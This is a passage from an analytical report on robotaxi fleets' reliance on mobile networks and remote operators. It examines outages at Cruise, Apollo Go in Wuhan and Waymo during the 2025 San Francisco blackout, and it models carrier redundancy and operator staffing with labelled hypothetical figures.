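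Asking the operator a question whose answer won't soon change avoids some of the problems caused by delay. The light may change a second after the operator says it is green, but an answer about which of several lights applies to the car's lane stays true for as long as the car waits there. The ADS can then monitor that light itself, provided it can read the light once the operator has identified it.

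A Waymo may keep driving while it waits for an answer to its request, and at 10 mph it covers 22 m in five seconds. By then it may have passed the cones or reached a point where the suggested path no longer makes sense. An answer to a moving car should therefore expire after a set distance as well as a set time.

Zoox promises that its cars won't act on dangerously outdated guidance. A company that makes this promise could test it on a closed track. An operator would tell a stopped car to go, and software would delay the instruction by ten seconds. In one run, testers would push a dummy into the car's path during the delay. In another, they would leave the path empty and turn the traffic light red. A car that checks only for obstacles would pass the first test but could fail the second.

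## Testing the mobile network and servers

If a car loses its connection completely, the fault may be in its modem, the mobile network or the company's own servers, and the pattern of failures is a good clue to which. If only one car drops out, the most likely cause is its modem. If every car in a neighbourhood drops out, the cause is probably the local masts. If cars all over a city drop out within a minute or two, the fault is probably in the company's servers or in the core network of the mobile phone company (the carrier), whose computers connect all its masts to the internet.

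### How a car loses its connection

The simplest cause of a lost signal is a gap in coverage. *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas* (2024) compares two carriers on one rural route. The first carrier's 4G covered the whole route, but its 5G didn't. The second carrier had neither on some stretches. Robotaxis mostly work in cities, where gaps are smaller, but a tunnel or an underground car park can also cut the signal completely.

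The network also has to hand a moving car's connection from one mast to the next, and data may briefly stall or go missing during the handover. In their Minneapolis tests, Fezeu and colleagues found that a looping and turning car could switch back and forth between masts within 15 seconds. A robotaxi that circles the block while waiting for a passenger makes the same kind of turns. In the tests, handovers raised the delay of sensor frames by up to 85%, while a fall in signal quality from good to poor raised it by about 48%.

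Crowds can disrupt the remote operator's video because carriers build their networks mainly for downloads. Phone users watch far more video than they send, but a robotaxi that needs help sends far more than it receives. When thousands of people at a concert upload clips at once, they compete with the car for the uplink, the part of the network that carries data from a device to the mast. The operator's video might freeze even while someone standing next to the car loads a web page without difficulty.

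The uplink is also physically weaker. A mast transmits with much more power than a modem can, so a strong signal at the car doesn't guarantee that the mast can receive the car's signal. For *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026), Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues drove a car with two modems, each on a different carrier, through urban, suburban and rural areas. They found that signal strength alone did not predict latency or reliability. Where coverage was poor, the modem's limited transmitting power seemed to matter a great deal.

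Masts can fail too. *On the resilience of cellular networks* (2023) separates isolated failures, such as a software error at one mast, from regional failures. In its simulations of Dutch networks, isolated failures had little effect on users because neighbouring masts cover overlapping areas. Disabling a small cluster of masts in the city of Enschede also made little difference. Floods, earthquakes and breaks in the backhaul (the lines that connect masts to the rest of the network) are more serious because they can disable a mast together with the neighbours that would otherwise have covered its area. A power cut as wide as San Francisco's in December 2025 could leave many masts running on batteries at the same time, and they would fail if the batteries ran out before power returned.

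The last possibility is that the company's own servers fail while the car, the masts and the carrier all work. This can cut off every car in the fleet, however good the signal is.

### Upload rates on real streets

Fezeu and colleagues repeatedly sent as much data as they could from a car travelling at 10 to 40 mph, with stops at junctions. These were the average rates:

| Carrier | Download | Upload |
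|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 262.9 Mbps | 47 Mbps |
| T-Mobile | 526.7 Mbps | 77.7 Mbps |
| Verizon | 570 Mbps | 71.8 Mbps |

One camera needs an estimated 8 Mbps, and a lidar sensor with 64 beams an estimated 277 Mbps. At average upload rates, a car could send five camera feeds over AT&T or nine over T-Mobile, but none of the three networks could carry the raw lidar data. Four cameras and one lidar would need 309 Mbps, about four times T-Mobile's average.

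That is fairly encouraging for an operator who mainly needs video. But the average covers both good and bad streets, and some of Verizon's capacity came from a very high radio frequency that obstacles block easily. The tests also date from 2025 or earlier, so the carriers may have improved their uplinks since.

If 5G fails, a modem can usually fall back on the same carrier's 4G, perhaps with little loss of quality. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) describes tests with a stationary car in a Luxembourg car park, where the median delay from camera to screen was 202 ms on 4G and roughly 10 to 20 ms less on 5G. The delays were similar because the 5G service was "non-standalone", meaning it ran through the same core network as the 4G. Falling back to 4G would therefore help a car that had driven out of 5G range, but not if the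 shared core failed. At the time of Fezeu and colleagues' tests, AT&T and Verizon also ran their 5G this way in Minneapolis, while T-Mobile had a separate 5G core.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2022 and 2023

Before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise had lost contact with its fleet more than once. On the evening of 18 May 2022, it lost contact with every car for 20 minutes. According to internal documents seen by WIRED for *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), the cars sat stopped in the street, and staff couldn't locate them or talk to the riders inside.

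They also couldn't reach the system that let Cruise's remote operators steer a stopped car to the side of the road, because it failed in the same outage that had stranded the cars.

Tiffany Testo, a Cruise spokesperson, replied that the cars stuck that evening "were able to move over" using fallback systems. Her statement and the internal documents could both be true, since a car can move to the edge of a lane and still be in the street. The cars' position logs for those 20 minutes would show how many got out of the way, but Cruise did not release any.

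On 28 June, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped working over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. Up to 20 of them jammed the city centre, some on pedestrian crossings. Near Golden Gate Park, several more boxed in a driver named Calvin Hu, another driver and a bus for disabled passengers. Hu escaped by driving over the kerb of the central reservation. When he came back on foot, the cars still hadn't moved, and someone who seemed to work for Cruise was trying to direct traffic around them.

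An anonymous Cruise employee wrote to California's utilities regulator in May that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity", and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them. Nobody has confirmed how often this happened, though two large outages within six weeks make the claim believable. However, a stopped robotaxi hasn't necessarily lost its connection. WIRED also describes three Cruise cars that were stuck at a crossing on 21 June for no known reason.

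The 2023 case is harder to explain. Late on a Friday night in August, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped on Vallejo Street in North Beach with their hazard lights on, blocked it for about 15 minutes, and then drove off. Aaron Peskin, who represented the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, asked Cruise what had happened. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* quotes the reply from Lauren Wilson, a Cruise government affairs manager. As Wilson understood it, the Outside Lands music festival had affected 4G connectivity and the ability of remote advisers "to route cars".

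The festival was in Golden Gate Park, about four miles away. A mast in a dense city usually covers much less than a mile, so a crowd in the park would not normally use up the capacity of the masts in North Beach. The explanation could still be right if festival traffic overloaded equipment serving a wider area, or if many festival-goers had moved to the bars by then. It could also be wrong, because Wilson worked in government affairs, replied by the next morning, and hedged the answer. If the festival was the cause, cars closer to the park should have had more trouble than those on Vallejo Street, and the carrier's records for that night would show whether the local uplink was full.

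Wilson's reply implies that the cars needed an operator to route them and couldn't get one. A full uplink could explain why they couldn't get one, but not why so many needed routing on one street. The first car to stop may have blocked those behind it. Stopped cars can also make network congestion worse. If 11 cars each tried to send 10 Mbps of video, they would need 110 Mbps from the masts around one street, more than any of the three average upload rates in Minneapolis.

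### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest known failure of this kind happened to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of stopped cars at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that some of the cars were stuck in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some cars behind them couldn't stop in time and hit them, but police reported no injuries.

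The passengers could open the doors. The officer said in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) that many chose not to because of the heavy traffic outside. Some spent up to two hours in their cars, according to Gioino (2026) in Fortune.

A stranded passenger is supposed to be able to call for help from inside the car. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes two passengers who waited for help. A man surnamed Lu, stuck on the Third Ring Road with lorries passing on both sides, repeatedly called the number on the rear-seat screen, but each call disconnected automatically. He eventually reached a telephone hotline, which promised to send a specialist. When nobody had come after nearly an hour, he called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 pm. A woman surnamed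 Zhou waited an hour and a half for a specialist before passing traffic police rescued her, and Apollo Go charged her the full fare.

But a third passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent in little more than ten seconds. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return by the Chinese finance site FintecDaily, repeats the passenger's account. According to the screen, staff were due within five minutes, but none had appeared after ten. The agent blamed a "network fault", offered a refund and let the passenger get out.

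Lu reached both the hotline and the police from an elevated road, so at least one carrier's masts were working there. The third passenger's SOS call went through from a stopped car, so that car may still have had a mobile connection, unless the button used a separate one. These calls, and the number of cars that stopped in different parts of the city, make a local coverage problem unlikely. A fault in Baidu's servers, or in the part of a carrier's network that served the cars, would fit the evidence.

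Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, similarly thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, stated as fact, without naming a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. The police had given only "system failure" as a preliminary finding. The city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation, but FintecDaily found in September that Baidu had still not disclosed a cause or explained what it had fixed.

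If the Chinese press is right, the cars stopped because they lost their connection to the people and servers behind them, not because they needed an operator and couldn't reach one. Most of them were presumably driving normally at 8:50 pm. The link was there to rescue a few cars in difficulty, but every car on the road had come to need it to keep moving, so losing it created the emergencies that the operators were there to handle. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the cars also failed to pull over. A company first has to decide whether a lost connection is a reason to stop at all, and then, as a separate design decision, where a disconnected car should stop. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require the car to cope by itself when the connection is unstable.

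It is also unclear why the outage wasn't bigger. Caixin reported that the Wuhan fleet had more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, so 100 cars would be less than a tenth of it. Most of the fleet may have been off the road that evening, or the fault may have affected only cars that used one server or one version of the software. If the fault was limited to one server, then dividing the fleet among several servers kept the outage from being much larger, which would be useful for other companies to know.

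China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars after the outage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). It had lifted the suspension by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). In early August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again call an Apollo Go in three of Wuhan's outer districts. The return seems to have been partial, since local officials were still describing road tests in one of those districts in November, ahead of a phased return to commercial service, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Apollo Go's user terms, updated on 18 August, now list network failure, interrupted communication and power failure as known risks that the passenger accepts.

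### Why two carriers can fail together

The usual remedy for a lost connection is a second SIM card from a different carrier. This is at least possible in almost every country, since *DSM-MoC as Baseline* (2022) counts only Djibouti, Eritrea and North Korea as having fewer than two mobile networks. The paper argues that the car should manage both connections itself. If a company relies on its one carrier to arrange the backup, a failure at that carrier could cut off both connections.

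How much a second carrier helps depends on whether the two fail in the same places. *Missed Interferers in Ray-Traced Radio Maps* (2026) models the coverage that a drone would get from two carriers at a height of 100 m. One covered 73.7% of the area, the other 80.8%, and the better of the two at each point covered 93.8%. If the gaps had been unrelated, the share without coverage would have been:

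26.3% × 19.2% = 5.0%

In the model it was 6.2%, so the gaps coincided about 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. That dependence is mild, and the second carrier was clearly worth having. Cars at street level, behind the same buildings, may do worse.

The study's best east–west route across the area was 9.4 km long and changed carrier 18 times, about once every 520 m. The model includes no penalty for changing carrier, but on a real link each change may interrupt the video.

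Dependence between carriers is much stronger when they use the same equipment. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes the growth of tower companies such as American Tower and Vantage Towers, which rent space on one mast to several carriers. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica Deutschland agreed to share access at thousands of sites. Sharing lowers the carriers' costs and fills gaps in coverage, but if a robotaxi has one SIM card from each carrier, both connections can go through the same mast.

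Two carriers on separate masts may still draw power from the same substation or rent fibre in the same trench. A digger that cuts the fibre there would disconnect both. The car's modems would show strong signals from both carriers' masts until the cut, so they would give no warning. Only the carriers and the owners of the masts and cables know the routes, and they may be reluctant to share them.

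In tests on real roads, Alvarez-Merino and colleagues found that the two carriers' problems in the rural area were partly correlated, so switching between them brought limited benefit. Another reason is that a modem that checks signal quality once a second can detect a drop only after it has begun, and at 30 mph the car travels 13 m between checks.

Sending every packet over both carriers avoids the wait, because the operator's workstation can use whichever copy arrives first. It also doubles the data, so the researchers tested a version that duplicates packets only when conditions look poor. When they replayed the recorded drives, this version was nearly as reliable as full duplication and added much less traffic. Krecht and colleagues point to multipath TCP, an internet protocol that spreads one connection over several networks and continues over the others if one fails.

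If a festival crowd has filled both carriers' uplinks, a dozen cars that each start sending everything twice will add to the congestion. Lowering the video quality before duplicating the data would probably be wiser. There is often time to do this, because Fezeu and colleagues found that the modem showed signs of trouble well before the streaming software reacted.

### What each remedy leaves behind

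A satellite link avoids most of what two carriers share on the ground, because it doesn't need a local mast, local mains power or the fibre under the street. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which sending duplicate data over 5G and satellite links greatly reduced latency spikes in both cities and the countryside. The main weakness is that the antenna needs a clear view of the sky, which tall buildings, tunnels and the deck of an elevated road can block. Some newer satellite services connect to ordinary phones through a carrier's network, so a car using one as its backup might still depend on that carrier's core.

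Short-range radio is another option. Cauchi and colleagues compared 5G in Modena with a system that links cars directly to roadside equipment, and suggested combining the two. A roadside unit at a difficult junction could keep working when the nearest mast is overloaded. But covering a whole city would take many units, and each needs its own power and data connection.

The table shows why it matters which causes of lost connection a remedy doesn't address. The figures are invented and give minutes of lost connection per 1,000 hours of driving. They assume that coverage gaps affect the two carriers independently, but that half of the minutes lost in crowds and three-quarters of those lost to power cuts and broken fibre affect both carriers at once. They also assume that the satellite link works 80% of the time, regardless of conditions on the ground.

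| Cause | One carrier | Two carriers | Two carriers and a satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, weak signal and handovers | 180 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Crowds | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| Power cuts and broken fibre | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| Company servers | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 272 | About 58 | About 21 |

With fully independent carriers, the second total would be about 13 minutes. The servers account for the same 12 minutes throughout, which is 4% of the lost time with one carrier and more than half of it in the last column. A server outage can also affect the whole fleet at once.

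A second set of servers in another city protects well against a fire or a local power cut, but less well against mistakes. Both sites can fail within seconds of each other if the company installs the same faulty update at both, or if they share a login system that fails and can no longer check who is allowed to connect. The company could reduce the risk from faulty updates by updating one site a day before the other and assigning half of a city's cars to each, so that a bad update would disconnect at most half the fleet.

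Vehicle tracking and voice calls to riders should have a separate path, even if the other functions share one. Cruise's outage in May 2022 would have been easier to handle if staff had still been able to see where the cars were and speak to the riders. A position report every few seconds and a voice call need little data, so they could run through a small independent service, with its own SIM card and servers, at a fraction of the cost of duplicating the video. In Wuhan, staff could have used a working voice line to tell Lu and Zhou what was going on, although it would not have moved the cars.

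Coverage maps are the cheapest remedy because a robotaxi company can make them from its own trips. The ADS could then avoid a street where the connection usually drops, or an operator could refuse to guide a car into one, although the maps could not predict a severed cable. The company should record upload speed, lost data and delay, because the findings of Alvarez-Merino and colleagues suggest that signal strength alone would be a poor guide. It should also keep separate maps for different hours, because a connection that works on a Tuesday morning may be useless when a stadium empties, and a weekly average would hide that.

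### Finding hidden dependence

An outsider can't inspect every mast and trench, but the company's own records can show whether its two carriers tend to fail together. If both modems record their connection every second, the calculation is short:

dependence = time both were down ÷ (share of time A was down × share of time B was down × total time)

A result near 1 means that the failures look unrelated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each carrier is down 0.5% of the time over 10,000 hours of driving. By chance alone, both would be down together for 15 minutes. If they were actually down together for ten hours, the result is 40, and something the carriers share is causing nearly all of the joint failures. Plotting those ten hours on a map and a calendar may reveal the cause, which is probably a shared mast or cable if the failures cluster around one place, or the crowd if they fall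 on concert nights.

The modems must keep recording while they are disconnected. If the company's servers compile the records from the messages they receive, the records will leave out the minutes when a car has no connection, which is when the network performs worst.

Records of ordinary days may not include a server failure, but a company can cause one deliberately. It could put ten cars on a closed track with an employee in each, leave some driving normally while operators help the others, and then switch off the server that connects them. Observers would note how many of the cars that needed no help stopped anyway, whether the SOS button in each car still reached a person, and whether the control room could tell where the cars were.

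They should then switch the server back on and keep watching. All ten cars will try to reconnect at the same moment, and a server that copes with ten might fail again under several hundred. The company can simulate the other cars in software, each sending its position, stored requests and video as soon as it connects.

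## Planning for events that stop many cars at once

Even with a perfect connection, a robotaxi can get no answer if every operator is busy with another car. This seems to have happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began stopping at junctions and in traffic lanes.

### The blackout, hour by hour

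Waymo gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January 2026. The city gave its own two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the emergency management, fire and police departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights go dark | Waymo |
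| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo in the way and have to move it | City |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote operators rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes | City |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | City |
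| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of stuck robotaxis reach their peak | City |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours of the blackout. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) describes a complaint about a Waymo stopped at a dark traffic light around 2:30 pm, but a few early cases don't really contradict the company.

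Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, over 96% of which ended when the car drove on by itself. Someone had to fetch the car in the remaining cases. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 of these, and Waymo notes that some of the cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and The Star put the figure at nearly 1,600. Both reported the number of stops as the number of cars. The 829 cars in the area averaged almost two long stops each.

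Waymo reasonably cautions that dark signals didn't cause all of these stops. Some cars were stuck in congestion, reacting to erratic drivers or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, as they might on any Saturday. Waymo didn't publish the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday, so nobody outside the company can subtract it from the total. The city's own records show 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before, and the city thinks staff were too busy to record many others.

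The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objected that the two-minute threshold leaves out much shorter stops, which can cause long tailbacks when the lights are out. The alliance also listed information missing from Waymo's filing, including the number of requests, the response times and the length of the stops. When city supervisors asked in March how long the cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to answer.

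According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a different dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings involved no long wait.

Between about 3 and 8 pm that day, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. In January, Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department's records show three instances, including the one involving the ambulance.

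### Why the answers came late

Waymo blames a backlog of requests from cars waiting for an operator to confirm that they could cross a junction with unlit signals. According to the blog post, the blackout produced a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which happened at about 5 pm according to the filing. The sun had set a few minutes earlier, so unlit signals may have become harder for the ADS to recognise just as evening traffic built up.

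Koopman had reached a similar view within two days. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He called this an "operational management failure".

The evidence for a backlog comes mostly from Waymo. The hotline offers some outside support, because Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers there. However, the city also describes an evening in June 2025, with no blackout, when dispatchers called the hotline five times and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. Long hold times could therefore be partly because the hotline was already understaffed.

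In over 96% of cases, the stopped cars drove on. This fits a backlog as well, because a car waiting for an answer drives on once it gets one. But a car would also drive on if it worked out the answer alone or if the traffic ahead cleared.

Many outside experts first suspected a loss of mobile service. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks, and the experts it quoted thought this had cut the cars off from their operators. The best evidence for this came from a Waymo spokesperson, who told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell on the Monday after the blackout that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had contributed to some of the delays. Neither Waymo's blog post the next day nor its explanation to the commission in January mentioned connectivity.

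Lost mobile service probably made things worse on some streets, but it probably wasn't the main cause, whereas in Wuhan a lost connection apparently was. Requests reach Waymo's operators over the mobile network, so a widespread loss of service would have reduced the number that got through, and Waymo recorded a surge. The timing does fit lost service, since masts that switched to batteries in mid-afternoon might have started to run out of power by 5 pm. Connection logs from the stopped cars would settle whether it was the main cause.

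A third possibility is that Waymo had enough operators but managed the queue badly. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this may have happened. He has seen companies with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, and thinks such a system could create "spiraling delays" beyond those a staff shortage would cause.

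Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars stand in a line and the operators answer the fifth car's request first, that car still can't move. By the time the road clears, the answer may be out of date and the car may have to send another request. A quarter of the city's 42 reports mention more than one driverless car. The taxi drivers' filing includes a photograph of at least ten Waymos lined up on a stretch of Broadway with a stop sign and no traffic light. A dark signal there can't have stopped them, though one further along might have.

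In March, Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a system for triaging operational problems. This suggests that its earlier arrangements were inadequate, but there is no public record of how it sorted requests on the night. Smith also wondered whether the cars had rejected the operators' advice, but no evidence of that has emerged.

### How long a queue takes to clear

A rough calculation helps show whether a backlog alone could have caused the delays. The result depends on how many operators were working, and the only published figure is Waymo's, about 70 agents on duty at any given time.

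The figure of 70 appears in both Waymo's letter to Markey and Waymo's blog. It describes worldwide staffing eight weeks after the blackout and includes the Event Response Team, which has other duties, so it is probably higher than the number of agents who could have helped San Francisco on the evening of 20 December. Waymo has not said how many agents were working that evening.

If all 70 agents are free and each request takes 30 seconds, they answer 140 requests a minute, so 400 waiting cars take 2.9 minutes to clear. If each request takes 90 seconds, perhaps because a dark and crowded junction is hard to judge, they answer about 47 a minute and the same queue takes 8.6 minutes.

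The slower pace also causes far more of the long stops that California counts. At 30 seconds per request, the agents would finish 280 requests within two minutes and leave 120 cars waiting longer. At 90 seconds, each agent could finish only one request in that time, so 330 cars would wait longer.

New requests keep arriving while the agents work through the old ones:

time to clear = cars waiting ÷ (agents ÷ minutes per request − new requests per minute)

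All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

| Agents available | Time per request | New requests per minute | Time to clear 400 waiting cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 seconds | None | 2.9 minutes |
| 70 | 90 seconds | None | 8.6 minutes |
| 70 | 90 seconds | 40 | 1 hour |
| 35 | 90 seconds | 20 | 2 hours |
| 70 | 90 seconds | 50 | Never, because the queue keeps growing |

If new requests rise from 40 to 50 a minute, a queue that would have cleared slowly never clears. A company running close to its limit might therefore see only slightly longer waits until shortly before its whole operation breaks down.

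If every one of the 7,000 crossings Waymo reported had produced a request, and all of them had happened between 2:30 pm and the suspension at 5:55 pm, agents would have received roughly 34 requests a minute. Seventy free agents could handle that rate even at 90 seconds per request. Both assumptions overstate the load, since Waymo says its cars ask only occasionally and the crossings were spread over the day.

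So at their average rate, confirmation requests at dark signals probably shouldn't have overwhelmed 70 agents. Far fewer agents may have been available, each request may have taken several minutes, or the requests may have come in a short burst. Cars may also have sent repeated requests, or requested help with the gridlock itself. Poor assignment of requests could have had the same effect as a shortage of agents, which gives Smith's conjecture some weight. Waymo could show which of these happened by publishing the number of requests, answers and available agents for each minute of that evening.

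### Why average demand is a poor guide

A fleet's average rate of requests for help provides one estimate of how many operators it needs. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by the researcher Goodall of the staff needed if every vehicle in the United States drove itself. Goodall assumed that each vehicle would need help once every 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case would take five minutes. On those assumptions, 19,072 operators working shifts could support the whole country.

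The paper argues that such a workforce could not support vehicles in a large emergency, and its own figures support this. Americans drive for 101 billion vehicle-hours a year, so on average about 11.5 million vehicles are on the road at once. If 1% of them needed help at the same time, there would be 115,000 vehicles to assist, or six for each operator even if every operator was working.

Ordinary staffing models assume that cars need help independently of one another. If an average of 20 cars need an operator at any moment, chance variation will then rarely push the number above 30, so 30 operators are enough almost all the time. If hundreds of cars need help at once because of a blackout, the yearly average hardly changes, but 30 operators are far too few to handle the requests.

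Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) built a staffing model in *Beyond Safety Drivers* for requests that arrive in large batches. They designed it for a proposed system in which one car in an uncertain situation sends many simulated versions of its near future to different operators at once. But the mathematics doesn't depend on why the requests arrive together, and they suggest applying it to disasters too.

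The model tracks the amount of unfinished work, which jumps whenever a batch of requests arrives and falls as operators work through it. A company can then calculate the chance that this backlog will exceed what its operators can handle, and hire enough people to keep that chance acceptably low. In the model, the number of operators needed grows in proportion to the size of the batches. Doubling a robotaxi fleet in one city therefore roughly doubles the number of operators the company needs for a blackout there, even if each car asks for help no more often than before.

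Better software can reduce the average number of help requests without reducing the number during a blackout. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen and that staffing will change accordingly. If it cuts staff in line with that average, and just as many cars request help in the next blackout, it will have fewer people to handle them.

### Judging Waymo's fixes

Waymo says it now has internal alerts that go off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Its staff took about 55 minutes to suspend the service after the surge began, so an alert could save most of an hour. But it goes off only once a queue is forming. Before the surge on 20 December, Waymo had detected dark signals from noon, and power cuts at its own facilities had led it to recall cars from about 3 pm. An alert based on the number of dark signals the cars encounter, or on the utility's outage map, would give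 operators more time.

The more promising fix is to keep cars from requesting help. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. If this removed 80% of the requests in the earlier example, 80 cars would be waiting instead of 400. Seventy agents taking 90 seconds per request would answer 70 of them in the first 90 seconds and the other ten within three minutes.

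It also removes a human check. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, when its cars had less experience. Thousands of successful crossings on 20 December are good evidence that the cars can usually manage alone. However, in their filing, the taxi drivers repeat an online observer's claim that some Waymos were running through dark junctions without stopping. The claim is weak evidence, but a car making that error wouldn't request confirmation, and a blackout marking wouldn't correct it.

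A blackout may also cut power to one street but not the next, and a signal may come back on while the region is still marked. A car should therefore use the marking to help explain a signal that looks dark, but never to overrule one that looks red. The marking has to reach the car over the mobile network, which may be failing. Waymo could reduce that dependence by letting a car infer that the power is out when it has just passed several dark signals.

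Neither fix would help much in an earthquake or a flood, when cars would send operators requests about rubble, closed roads and people in the street. For those events, a company needs ways to handle a queue it can't prevent.

### Coping with a queue

Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having problems. An earlier suspension would have helped, since every new trip put another car among the dark traffic signals. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 pm, nearly an hour after the surge began, and didn't announce it until a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, says he phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, but it isn't clear whether he called before or after Waymo decided to suspend service.

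But suspending rides doesn't clear the streets. The city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension, when cars still had to finish trips, park or drive back through the same junctions, and some depots may still have had no power. Suspending rides also strands people when trains and trams aren't running, as many weren't that night. A gradual response might work better. The company could stop accepting trips into the affected area when the first group of signals goes dark, and suspend the whole service if the oldest unanswered request has waited more than, say, one minute.

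Zoox's letter says the company monitors how busy its operators are in real time and, if they are overloaded, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more operators or move work to another centre. Linking the number of cars on the road to the number of free operators is sound, but a sudden event can strand cars that are already out, so the company also needs some spare capacity in advance.

A company can make better use of its existing operators by triaging requests. A car blocking an ambulance should come first, followed by cars that are holding up others. Operators could also answer once for all the cars waiting at a junction. If the 400 waiting cars stood in groups of five, 80 answers would establish which signals were dark, and 70 operators taking 90 seconds per answer could give them all within three minutes. Each car would still have to check for itself when it could cross safely.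 But a wrong answer would mislead five cars instead of one, so a second person should probably confirm any shared answer.

Reserve staff are a more expensive solution. If each request takes 90 seconds, an agent can finish only two in three minutes, so a company would need 200 agents to answer 400 requests in that time, nearly three times Waymo's published number. Waymo says it can deploy additional agents when needed, and it has incident managers and more than 100 specialists on call. But specialists who coordinate the response don't necessarily answer cars' requests. People called in from home would arrive too late for the first requests, though they would be more useful in an outage that lasts all evening.

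More remote operators wouldn't have helped the delayed ambulance much. The city's dispatchers first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when a field team would arrive. A company also needs enough roadside crews, stationed around the city so that they don't all have to cross the same gridlock.

Emergency services also need a line to the company that is answered quickly even when many cars stop at once. On 20 December, the same surge delayed answers to the cars and to the dispatchers who were trying to report them. Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted at the March hearing that the company "did not perform well" on this, and said it now keeps a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. For this to work, the company must not reassign the people on that line to the queue of cars.

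Koopman suggests holding mock disaster drills with city officials. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and to have companies test those plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road. Waymo could start by replaying the requests of 20 December to its agents, with more requests added because its fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in February to nearly 4,000 by August. To make the exercise realistic, it should give some agents other work, start without warning and have a dispatcher call the hotline partway through.

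### The Fourth of July

Faster answers from remote operators won't prevent every mass stall. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show, and Waymos blocked junctions as the crowds tried to leave. The Star reports that some drivers were stuck behind the cars for more than three hours.

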